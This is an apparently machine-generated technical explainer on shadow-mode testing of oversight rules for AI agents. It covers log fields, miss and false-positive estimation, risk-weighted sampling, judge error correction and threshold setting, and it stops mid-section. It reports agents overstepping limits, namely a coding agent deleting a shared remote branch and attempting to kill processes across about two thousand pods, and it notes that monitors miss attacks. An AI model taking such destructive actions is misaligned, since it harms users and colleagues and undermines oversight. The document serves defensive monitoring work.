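# Tuning AI agent oversight rules from shadow-mode logs before enforcing them

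## What a shadow log records and what it is used to decide

An AI agent is software that lets a large language model carry out a task step by step, using tools such as a command line, a web search or a file reader. Each action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. Agents make mistakes, and text they read can steer them, so operators often add an oversight rule, which is a written condition or a trained classifier that determines, before a call runs, whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person.

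An operator can run such a rule in enforcement, where its decisions take effect, or in shadow mode, which some vendors call log-only or observe mode. In shadow mode, the software evaluates the rule on live activity and logs each decision, but the decision does not affect the call. The rule's owner reads the log, changes the rule where it would have blocked the wrong things, and then decides whether to promote it, which means moving it from shadow mode to enforcement.

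### The same call in both modes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. One of its examples comes from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a body of code. Local branches sit on the user's own machine, while remote ones sit on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a delete command. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Claude Code also ships with a default rule, "Git Destructive", that explicitly covers deleting remote branches. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the rule's wording in a blog post.

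The table follows one such deletion through both modes. The entries are invented, but the split between "decision" and "effective decision" comes from a system that Shaw built and tested (*One Policy, Four Interception Points*, 2026). The effective decision is what actually happened to the call.

| Field | Shadow mode | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Full call | delete remote branch `login-old` | delete remote branch `login-old` |
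| State acted on | branch holds a colleague's unmerged work | branch holds a colleague's unmerged work |
| User's request | "clean up old branches" | "clean up old branches" |
| Rule version | git-destructive, version 12 | git-destructive, version 12 |
| Decision | deny | deny |
| Effective decision | allow | deny |
| Immediate result | branch deleted | call cancelled, reason returned to agent |
| Later outcome | colleague reports lost work the next day | none, since the deletion never ran |

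Both columns show the same decision, but everything below it differs. *Agentao* (2026), which specifies a runtime for tool-using agents, requires the event log to record a decision, a start and an end for an allowed call, and a decision and a cancelled outcome for a denied one. A shadow entry mixes the two patterns by recording a denial followed by a completed call. Of the two entries, only the shadow entry can show that the denial would have been right, because the call ran.

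### What the log has to hold

Each entry needs enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the call was acceptable and for the owner to replay it. Replay means applying a new or changed rule to recorded traces without running the calls again. A trace is the sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of a call that sends an email. The record holds a fingerprint of the call, the policy version, a fingerprint of the system's state and the decision, which was to wait for a person's approval. Replaying the call with identical inputs gives the same decision, but a stricter policy or a different state gives a denial.

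A fingerprint can prove that the state has not changed, but it does not contain the facts needed to evaluate a new rule. If version 13 of the branch rule depends on whether a branch holds unmerged work, the log must contain that fact. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires only that replay preserve the state that bears on the decision, not that it reconstruct the whole outside world.

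Ordinary decision logs supply about half of the fields in the table. *Decision Logs*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, lists the input to each decision, the policy revision, the result and the time. The log can also keep the answers to outside lookups that the policy made, for use in replay. The user's request and the state appear only if the operator put them into the input, and some products restrict what the input can contain. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, a written policy in Amazon's agent platform can use only the tool's input parameters as context. For the branch deletion, those could be just the command and the branch name, which is too little for a reviewer to judge the case. The operator has to log the rest elsewhere and join it to the decision log.

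A shadow log is more useful if it records more than the current rule uses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company gave its classifier more context after outside testers found attacks it had missed. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. A log limited to the older classifier's inputs would have been no use for replaying the newer one.

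The log should also record the full call, because decisions alone may not reveal a fault in the software that passes calls to the rule. Shaw deliberately broke that software so that it dropped the calls' arguments. In 97 of 217 such cases the decision did not change, and only comparing the recorded request with the original exposed the fault. An owner who tuned the rule from those decisions alone would not have known that it never received the arguments.

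Some calls leave no entry in the log. In Shaw's system, a very large integer in an argument kept one of the four checkpoints from consulting the rule. Under the default setting, the call then went ahead and a counter of "evidence gaps" rose by one. Shaw's study tested only one system with synthetic requests, but missing entries are a common risk. Open Policy Agent, for example, drops log events when they arrive faster than a configured limit, so a burst of calls from a runaway agent could go unrecorded.

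The later outcome is the hardest field to fill, because nobody knows it when the software writes the entry. Someone has to add it afterwards from incident reports, restored files or complaints.

### Right and wrong decisions

After a reviewer judges a call, the rule's decision on it falls into one of four classes. "Positive" means the rule flagged the call, either to block it or to send it to a person.

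| | Rule flags the action | Rule lets the action through |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is unacceptable** | true positive | false negative |
| **Action is acceptable** | false positive | true negative |

Three ratios summarise the table:

- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the rule flags: false positives divided by all acceptable actions.
- The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of unacceptable actions that the rule lets through: false negatives divided by all unacceptable actions.
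- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are in fact unacceptable: true positives divided by everything flagged.

Suppose a rule checks 10,000 calls, of which 50 are unacceptable, and flags 40 of the unacceptable calls along with 100 acceptable ones. Its false positive rate is about 1% (100 of 9,950), its miss rate is 20% (10 of 50), and its precision is about 29% (40 of 140). Most of the calls it flags are acceptable, even though its false positive rate is low.

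In that example, the shadow log alone gives only one number, the 140 flagged calls. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs in production on users' requests and agents' final responses, but not on the tool calls in between. According to the paper, block rates and disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one identify cases worth investigating, but they are not error rates, which require examples with known labels.

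The measured error rate depends on how ambiguous cases are labelled. Pal and colleagues tested their guardrail on messages that joined a legitimate request to a forbidden one, and it blocked 92.2% of them. The false positive rate over the whole test was 3.6% when they labelled these messages as ones to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as ones to approve, though the guardrail's behaviour was the same. Likewise, whether blocking the branch deletion counts as a success or an error depends on what "clean up old branches" authorised, and the owner has to decide that before counting anything.

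### The tuning cycle

The usual cycle has five steps: observe, review, adjust, replay, enforce. The owner of the branch rule, for example, might run it in shadow mode for some weeks and then read a sample of the log, including calls the rule did not flag. If many of the flagged deletions involved branches that the agent had created and merged an hour earlier, the owner would add an exception for those and replay the new version over the recorded calls.

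The calls that matter in the replay are those on which the two versions differ. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) calls this set a decision diff. It contains the calls that a candidate rule newly allows, newly sends to review or newly denies, and people can inspect it before the rule goes live. The diff is cleanest when the rule is deterministic, and *VeriWeave Govern* keeps language models out of the final decision largely for that reason. If the rule is a language model, some of the differences may be random variation that would also appear between two runs of the same version.

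Uber's version of the cycle adds safeguards against misleading results. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those that test it, and they put near-duplicates and related conversations in the same set. A candidate policy must pass on three sets of cases: clear-cut behaviour, attacks, and a sample of live traffic. After human review, it runs in shadow mode on sampled production traffic, then is enforced on a limited scale, and finally everywhere. The same frozen copy of the policy goes through all these stages, so the team enforces the version it observed.

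Tracking versions takes some care even after promotion. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), on a company-wide gateway for language-model traffic, describes an interface that shows a policy's saved revision separately from the enforced one, because a change takes time to reach every server. A log entry stamped with the wrong revision would attribute one rule's decisions to another.

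### Two switches in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. A policy engine holds the operator's policies, and a gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against those policies before allowing or denying access (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

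AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two ways to make this system log without blocking, both called LOG_ONLY. When the whole engine is set to LOG_ONLY, the gateway ignores the engine's decisions, so none of its policies can block a call. A single policy can also be set to LOG_ONLY, in which case it only logs while the others keep enforcing. A policy can block a call only if its own setting is ACTIVE and the engine's is ENFORCE. Both are the defaults, so a new policy starts blocking immediately unless its owner chooses otherwise.

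Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tried the engine-wide switch on a preview version, with a policy that capped refunds at $1,000. Refunds of $500 and $2,000 both went through, and the application log had the same kind of success entry for each. The denial of the $2,000 refund appeared only in a tracing record, which the operator enables separately. Someone who read only the application log would have concluded that the policy allowed both refunds.

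AWS counts how often each policy matched a request and how often it would have changed the final decision. AWS calls the second count, LogOnlyDecisionFlips, the key signal for promotion. A sustained zero means that promoting the policy will not block current traffic, but it doesn't show that the policy is useful, because a policy whose condition never matches anything also scores zero and would stop no harmful calls. The engine computes each log-only policy's flips against the active policies alone. If two log-only policies forbid the same call, the call counts as a flip for each, and the sum overstates what promoting both would block.

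Some policies use a classifier that gives each request a confidence score, and the policy's owner must choose a threshold. AWS advises starting with a plausible value such as 0.7, collecting scores over days or weeks of real traffic, and comparing them with labelled examples. An owner without labels should sample requests from the high, middle and low ranges and classify them by hand. In AWS's worked example, the command that promotes the policy also lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. The enforced version has therefore never run in shadow mode, and the case for it depends on the recorded scores. Uber's frozen copy avoids this but requires another round of observation.

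### Why operators wait, and what waiting costs

Rules are worth testing in shadow mode because a wrong block stops legitimate work. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing in LOG_ONLY mode first to avoid unintended denials and harm to production traffic. The harm from a wrong block depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. At that rate, the system wrongly blocks an average of one in every 250 acceptable calls it checks, which is tolerable if the agent only has to retry but a serious nuisance if the whole session is lost.

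In shadow mode, a rule logs harmful actions but does not stop them. One of the incidents Anthropic credits its classifier with preventing was an attempt by Claude to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. Further deletions were queued that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In shadow mode, the same classifier would have logged the attempt correctly, but the jobs would have been lost. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says that rules run over logs after the fact can support audits and escalation but cannot meet a regulation that requires prevention. A shadow rule reaches its decision earlier than those rules do, but it does not prevent the action either.

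An operator can limit the harm let through during a trial by putting only the new policy in log-only mode, which leaves the existing protections in force. Switching a whole engine to log-only suspends them all, so it makes sense mainly before any policy is enforced. A shorter trial also lets less harm through, but it leaves fewer unacceptable calls to count, which makes the estimated miss rate little better than a guess.

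The value of delaying enforcement depends on how well the owner can count errors when most log entries are unlabeled, and on whether a log recorded without blocking predicts what happens under enforcement. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts replay of saved runs when a person reviews only the finished result, but requires a live run or a simulation when an intervention changes what the agent does next. Agents may also adapt to the rule itself. In *agent-risk* (2026), telling agents in their prompt about a gate made them abandon tasks more often than replay of the earlier logs had predicted.

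## Estimating false positives and false negatives from a log

To estimate error rates from a shadow log, someone has to label actions as harmful or acceptable. Reviewers look for false positives among the actions the rule flagged and false negatives among the rest. This section uses an invented example throughout, in which a company logs 100,000 agent actions in shadow mode and its rule flags 500 of them. Reviewers read all 500 and judge 50 to be harmful. They also read a random sample of 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged actions and find one that is harmful.

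### What each sample can measure

Of the 500 flagged actions, 50 were harmful, so the rule's precision is 10%. If the rule had flagged 50,000 actions, reviewing a random sample of them would have been enough to estimate precision. Reviewing flagged actions can't reveal the harmful actions the rule missed, however. A rule could flag 500 actions in each of two logs, 50 of them harmful each time, and miss no harmful actions in one log but a thousand in the other.

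The sample of unflagged actions can be used to estimate how many harmful actions the rule missed. One harmful action in a sample of 2,000 is 0.05%, and 0.05% of the 99,500 unflagged actions is about 50. The rule caught another 50, so there were about 100 harmful actions in total, and the false negative rate is near 50%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
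| **Acceptable** | 450 | 99,450 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The rule classifies 99.5% of all actions correctly but misses half of the harmful ones. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter with the same flaw. On 1.7 million news comments, its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only 33% of the toxic ones. They also use "false negative rate" to mean the share of unflagged content that breaks the rules. For the rule above, that share is 0.05%, while the miss rate is 50%, so anyone quoting a false negative rate should give its denominator.

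The estimate of 50 misses rests on one harmful action in a sample of 2,000. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.0013% to 0.278%. If the rate were 0.0013%, a sample of that size would contain at least one harmful action only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.278%, the sample would contain at most one only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates by 99,500 gives a range of roughly 1 to 277 misses. Since the rule caught 50 harmful actions, the corresponding range for its miss rate is about 2.5% to 85%.

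Labeling more actions narrows the interval, but slowly. If the reviewers read 10,000 unflagged actions and found five harmful ones, the interval would still run from 16 to 116 misses, or a miss rate of 24% to 70%. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the share of violations in unflagged content to within a fifth of its value. For a share of one in 2,000, that would take about 190,000 random labels by the usual formula, nearly twice the number of unflagged actions in the log. Correcting for the log's finite size reduces this to about 65,000, which is still most of the log.

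### Base rates and precision

The rule's false positive rate is 450 of 99,900, or 0.45%, close to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its staff's tool calls. Nine out of ten flags are nevertheless wrong. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained the discrepancy with Bayes' theorem. Where I is an intrusion and A an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is:

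P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [ P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I) ]

In the example, the base rate P(I) is 0.1%, the detection rate P(A | I) is 50%, and the false positive rate P(A | not I) is 0.45%. The numerator is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and the denominator is 0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.0045, or about 0.005. P(I | A), the probability that a flagged action is harmful, is therefore about 10%. It is this low because there are 999 acceptable actions for every harmful one, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than there are harmful actions.

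Raising the detection rate would increase precision only slightly. If the rule caught all 100 harmful actions with the same number of false positives, precision would rise to 18%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% without changing the detection rate would raise precision to 50%.

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. A detector that catches 70% of the intrusive records and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records has a precision of about 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision is only 2% even when the detector catches every intrusive record. Axelsson expected that the security officer would soon stop reacting to alarms at that rate.

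Published precision figures therefore depend on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models as predictive monitors, assumes that 8% of user queries are malicious. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and its precision is at least 70%. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a false positive rate of about 2.8%. At the example's base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be below 3%.

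### When the sample contains no harmful action

Suppose the reviewers had found nothing in their 2,000 unflagged actions. If the true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of drawing n actions without a harmful one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the sample fails to rule out, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2,000, this upper bound is 0.15%, or 149 misses in the unflagged part of the log. The rule caught 50 cases, so its miss rate could be as high as 75% even though the sample contained no misses.

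The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The exact expression is just as easy to use and, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out, also works for smaller samples and other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper bound from the clean sample of 2,000 is 229 misses.

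The same bound applies to false positives. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) checked a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and found no false positives among 27 true negatives. If those 27 were a simple random sample, the bound would allow a false positive rate of up to 10.5%. The bound also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 2,000 sampled actions were database commands, finding no harmful ones among them would still allow almost 5% of database commands to be harmful.

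*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects. The formula treats every clean label as correct, so a log with too little detail to judge a branch deletion will make the bound look better than it is.

### Sampling by risk score

In a plain random sample, most of the actions reviewers label are ones nobody would doubt, such as reading a file. If the rule produces a score, or if the owner can run a second classifier over the log, reviewers can sample riskier-looking unflagged actions at a higher rate. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each sampled action by the inverse of its chance of selection. In *Counting the Uncounted*, this weighting made the single miss in the sample count as 4.9 misses.

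Suppose, in the running example, that 4,500 of the unflagged actions scored just below the rule's threshold and that 40 of the 50 misses are among them. The other 95,000 contain the remaining 10. Neyman allocation, the best split of a fixed number of labels, gives each group a share proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's harmful share. Here, the group near the threshold gets 600 labels and the rest get 1,400. Each harmful action found in the first group counts as 7.5 misses, and each one in the second counts as 68. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 50 misses to about 31.

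Sampling by score narrows the interval but hardly improves the worst case. The 1,400 labels in the low-scoring group will usually reveal no misses, and by the zero-event formula that result still allows about 200 misses there. The method is efficient for counting misses with somewhat raised scores, but poor at ruling out misses with low scores.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples this way every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score raised to a power, with a small constant added so that every item has some chance. In the paper's simulation, raising the power from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, because the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. A power of 4 made the interval 2.9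 times as wide as a power of 1, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. Degrading the score left the estimate unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63%, so a poor score means more labels are needed for the same precision. Weighting can't correct for calls that never reached the log, because they have no chance of selection.

Neyman allocation needs the harmful share of each group, which the owner is trying to estimate. Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each group, and in their simulations the best designs saved up to half the labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) instead gives each group labels in proportion to its size, then favours the riskier items within it. On one handwritten-digit task, this method's estimate of the overall error rate from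 100 labels was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On another digit task, sampling by score without groups did better, so the gain depends on how well the groups and scores fit the task.

When the owner compares two versions of a rule, the natural groups are the actions on which the versions agree and those on which they differ. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on voice-command detectors, gives an example where the models disagree on 10% of recordings. If the expected false positive rates are 20% where they disagree and 5% where they agree, about 17% of the labels should go to the disagreements. The rest should go to the agreements, because labelling only the disagreements shows which version is better but not how good either one is.

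### Seeded tests

If the log has too few harmful actions, the owner can add seeded tests, which are known bad actions placed in the stream to see whether the rule flags them. If the rule catches 285 of 300 seeded actions, its miss rate on them is 5%, with an exact confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The tester knows where the seeded actions are, so nobody has to search 99,500 unflagged actions for misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors in a similar way, on prepared cases of misbehaviour and acceptable conduct.

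Seeded actions also test the whole path from the agent's call to the log entry. Shaw's dropped-argument fault would show up as soon as a seeded command with a dangerous argument went unflagged. Seeded actions really run in shadow mode, so they must act on something expendable, such as a decoy branch. The owner must also exclude them from the log's ordinary counts, or they will inflate the precision and the base rate.

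Seeded tests are limited because they measure only the cases someone thought to insert. Axelsson defines the detection rate as the rate measured on known intrusive scenarios, but his formula applies it to all intrusions. Suppose the seeded actions are all explicit delete commands, and the rule catches 95% of them. If half of the real harmful actions are explicit delete commands and the other half are deletions inside scripts, of which the rule catches 5%, the overall miss rate is 50%. The seeded miss rate of 5% and the log's estimate of 50% would then both be correct.

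Seeded tests are best for checking whether a rule fails on a known danger, both initially and after each change. They don't measure how common the dangers are or what share of real harm resembles the tests. Adding variants helps, especially ones modelled on misses that reviewers found in the random sample, but of the two methods, only the random sample can uncover a kind of harm nobody expected.

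### Errors in the labels

All the figures so far depend on the reviewers' labels being correct. Reviewers make mistakes, and so does a model judge, which is a language model that labels actions in place of a person. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful actions (its sensitivity) and 99.9% of acceptable ones (its specificity). For the 500 flagged actions, the measured precision would be about 9.1%, close enough to the true 10%. Of the 2,000 unflagged actions, the judge would label 2.9 as harmful on average, and two of these would actually be acceptable. Scaled up to the full log, the estimate would be 144 missed harmful actions, almost three times the true number.

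Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations at Pinterest. If 0.1% of views are violations and a judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%, roughly half of the views the judge flags will be false positives.

The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction. If θ is the true harmful share, the share that the judge marks as harmful is:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

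Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the unflagged sample, the estimate is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, which recovers the true rate of 0.05%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for model judges.

The correction works only if the owner knows the judge's error rates, and at this base rate the owner needs to know them very precisely. If the owner believed that the judge's false positive rate was 0.15% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected share would fall below zero. A calibration set of 1,000 acceptable actions with one error is too small to distinguish these rates, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that compares points in scientific reviews, after calibrating it on 164 pairs.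 The judge was wrong on three of the 94 dissimilar pairs. A judge with that error rate would mark about 64 acceptable actions as harmful in the sample of 2,000, which contains only one harmful action.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Its core is the variance of the corrected estimate. With n judged actions, m₀ acceptable calibration cases and m₁ harmful ones, and writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is:

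[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When θ is tiny, the last term in the numerator is close to zero, so uncertainty about the judge's specificity matters far more than uncertainty about its sensitivity. In the running example, the paper's rule for dividing calibration labels would put about 69 labels on acceptable actions for each one on a harmful action.

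Lee and colleagues also examine when a calibrated judge is better than having people label a random sample directly, given the same number of human labels. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the cases are positive. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested did better than direct labeling. By their formula, a judge equally accurate on harmful and acceptable actions would need to be right at least 99.95% of the time to do better than direct labeling at the example's rate of one miss in 2,000.

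When misses are rare, a judge works better as a filter. Run over all 99,500 unflagged actions, the judge in the example would mark about 144, and people who read those 144 would find about 45 of the 50 misses. Reading 2,000 random actions found one. The 45 confirmed misses give a lower bound on the miss rate. To estimate how many misses the judge overlooked, the owner still needs a random sample of the actions that neither the rule nor the judge flagged.

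The share of harmful actions that the judge misses depends on which harmful actions are in the sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the harmful share differs between the calibration set and the log, as long as the judge's error rates on harmful and acceptable cases are the same in both. An owner may therefore add extra harmful cases to the calibration set. But the harmful actions left among the unflagged are those the rule missed, and a judge built on a similar model may miss them for the same reasons. A sensitivity measured on easier cases will then be too high. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by having people check a random part of the same sample that the judge labels.

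*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's error rates differ between two models, correcting both models' results with one model's calibration can produce a confident conclusion that the weaker model is better. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On biology exam questions, one judge's value was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The same problem could arise with an oversight log if a judge calibrated on one agent's traces is used to compare two agents, or the same agent before and after an upgrade.

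Two other methods use the same error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit that the owner tests the judge's figure against, rather than the figure itself. With the example's judge, a limit of 0.1% on harmful actions becomes a limit of 0.19% on actions marked harmful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds bounds on how bad the judge can plausibly be, which makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce but biases it slightly.

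The correction also applies to human reviewers, but they must be measured against a better reference. Dobi and colleagues use the majority vote of three people, which they report differs measurably from a single person's review. For the few actions with a later outcome, such as a colleague's report of lost work, that outcome can serve as the reference.

### Calls from the same session

An agent that misreads "clean up old branches" may delete 30 branches in a row, leaving 30 harmful calls in the log from one mistake. Suppose one such session produced 30 of the 50 harmful flagged actions in the example. Without it, precision would be 20 of 470, or about 4%. The 10% figure still describes this log correctly, because the reviewers read every flagged action, but it is an unreliable forecast of next month's precision.

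The same distinction applies to the unflagged sample. The 2,000 actions came at random from the whole log, so the interval of 1 to 277 misses is valid for this log however the misses cluster. It is too narrow for future traffic, and it would be wrong even for this log if the reviewers had read whole sessions. For example, if they had read 40 sessions of 50 calls and found no harmful calls, they could not use the 0.15% bound for 2,000 independent calls, because the zero-event bound would apply to the 40 sessions and allow harmful calls in up to 7% of all sessions.

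A common way to get a realistic confidence interval is to resample sessions rather than individual calls. The owner draws as many sessions as the log holds, with replacement, and computes the precision or miss rate on that draw. The owner repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples 82 scientific papers this way, each of which contributed many comparisons, and also redraws the judge's error rates each time. When a log contains very few harmful sessions, resampling cannot make up for the ones it lacks.

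The owner should also keep calls from one session together when separating tuning cases from test cases, as Uber does with related conversations. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phones, splits its data by whole runs where possible.

### From costs to a threshold

If a rule scores each action, its owner has to choose the score at which it starts to block. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a wrong block, and allowing it costs p × M, where M is the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is cheaper when:

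p > F / (F + M)

If a wrong block wastes 10 minutes and a missed harm takes 2,000 minutes to repair, the threshold is 10 / 2,010, or about 0.5%. The example's rule is then well worth enforcing despite its 10% precision, since its 450 wrong blocks would waste 4,500 minutes and its 50 correct ones would save 100,000. The calculation assumes that a correct block prevents the harm and that a wrong one wastes only 10 minutes.

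The owner should set the threshold based on the share of harmful actions just around it, not on the average precision, and keep lowering it as long as more than 0.5% of the actions in the next band down are harmful. Measuring a share that small takes hundreds of labels in each band.

A third option is to send the action to a person. If a review takes one minute and the reviewer is always right, review loses less on average than allowing when p is above 1/2,000, and less than blocking when p is below 90%. Almost every doubtful action should then go to a person. In practice, the reviewer's attention limits how many actions can be reviewed, for the reason Axelsson gave. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

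The formula applies to probabilities, and a classifier's confidence score may not be one. AWS suggests a threshold of 0.7 as a starting point. If the score were a probability, that threshold would be right only if a wrong block were more than twice as bad as a missed harm, and few owners of a rule against destructive commands would accept that. A team needs to measure what share of actions at each score is harmful, using the labelled sample, before it can use the formula to set a threshold.

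Some owners cannot quantify the harm of a miss but can name a miss rate they would tolerate. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) accept only versions of a guardrail's instructions for which the exact upper bound on missed attacks is below a set limit. Among those, they pick the version that lets the most legitimate requests through.

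Their method also corrects for testing many versions of a rule on the same labelled cases, since one of them may do well by luck. It divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of versions. For a version that misses none of 300 labelled attacks, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1% if it was the only one tested and 2% if it was one of 20. This correction works when all the versions exist before the test. It doesn't cover an owner who reads the misses, rewrites the rule and tests it again on the same cases, because the new rule has been fitted to those cases. For that situation, Jawad and colleagues have a second procedure that reveals only coarse results from the protected cases and stops when a fixed allowance is used up.

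### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a recipe for choosing a threshold so that the expected rate of some error stays below a limit α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it works for any score, however poor, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. A poor score merely leads to a stricter threshold. Applied to the miss rate of an oversight rule, the steps are:

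1. Collect n harmful actions with their scores, as a calibration set.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of them the rule would miss.
3. Choose the most permissive threshold for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

The added 1 counts the next harmful action as a miss. With 99 harmful actions, the threshold may miss up to nine under a 10% limit and none under a 1% limit. With fewer than 99, the method cannot guarantee the 1% limit unless the rule blocks everything.

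In the running example, the rule flagged 50 of the 51 known harmful actions. A threshold calibrated on those 50 would appear to miss almost nothing, because they all scored high enough to be flagged. The calibration set has to represent harmful actions in general, including those the rule lets through, and the random sample of 2,000 supplied only one of the latter. The method needs a representative set of labelled harmful actions to produce a threshold with a guarantee, and it doesn't help collect that set.

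The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on medical images with a 10% limit on the miss rate, using 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits often exceeded the limit. An owner who will calibrate only once may prefer the bound that Jawad and colleagues use, which holds with a stated probability for the rule actually chosen.

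The choice of which rate to limit also matters. In *CORA*, Feng and colleagues limit the harmful actions that the agent carries out as a share of all actions, with 1% as an example limit. In the running example only 0.1% of actions are harmful, so a rule that blocked nothing would meet that limit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a similar problem within a single tool call, where a limit on the call as a whole can hide errors in the one field that matters, such as the recipient of a payment. It therefore sets a separate threshold and limit for each type of field.

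The method requires that a stricter threshold never increase the error, which is true of misses counted on a fixed set of actions. It also requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the next harmful action could just as easily have been one of those in the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to rare, severe losses and still requires both conditions.

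If the owner knows how the mix of cases has changed, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration cases. Feng and colleagues do this for changes in which phone apps people use. For an unknown change, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only a loose bound, which adds up the differences between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's distribution. A difference of 0.01 for each of 100 calibration cases is enough to make the bound meaningless. Promoting the rule to enforcement puts exchangeability in doubt, because the calibration cases come from agents that the rule had never blocked.

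## Why a log taken without blocking may not predict enforcement

A shadow log records what agents do when nothing stops them. How well it predicts enforcement depends on when the rule acts. Chatrath and colleagues call oversight trajectory-invariant if the decision comes after the agent has finished, so changing the rule cannot change the trace, and trajectory-dependent if an intervention changes what the agent, the user or the reviewer sees and does next.

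### When saved runs are enough

Suppose an agent drafts replies to support tickets, and a rule accepts drafts with a high confidence score and sends the others to a person. The agent writes the same drafts whatever the threshold, so the owner can try every threshold on one set of saved runs. For a threshold τ, the share of replies that end up correct is:

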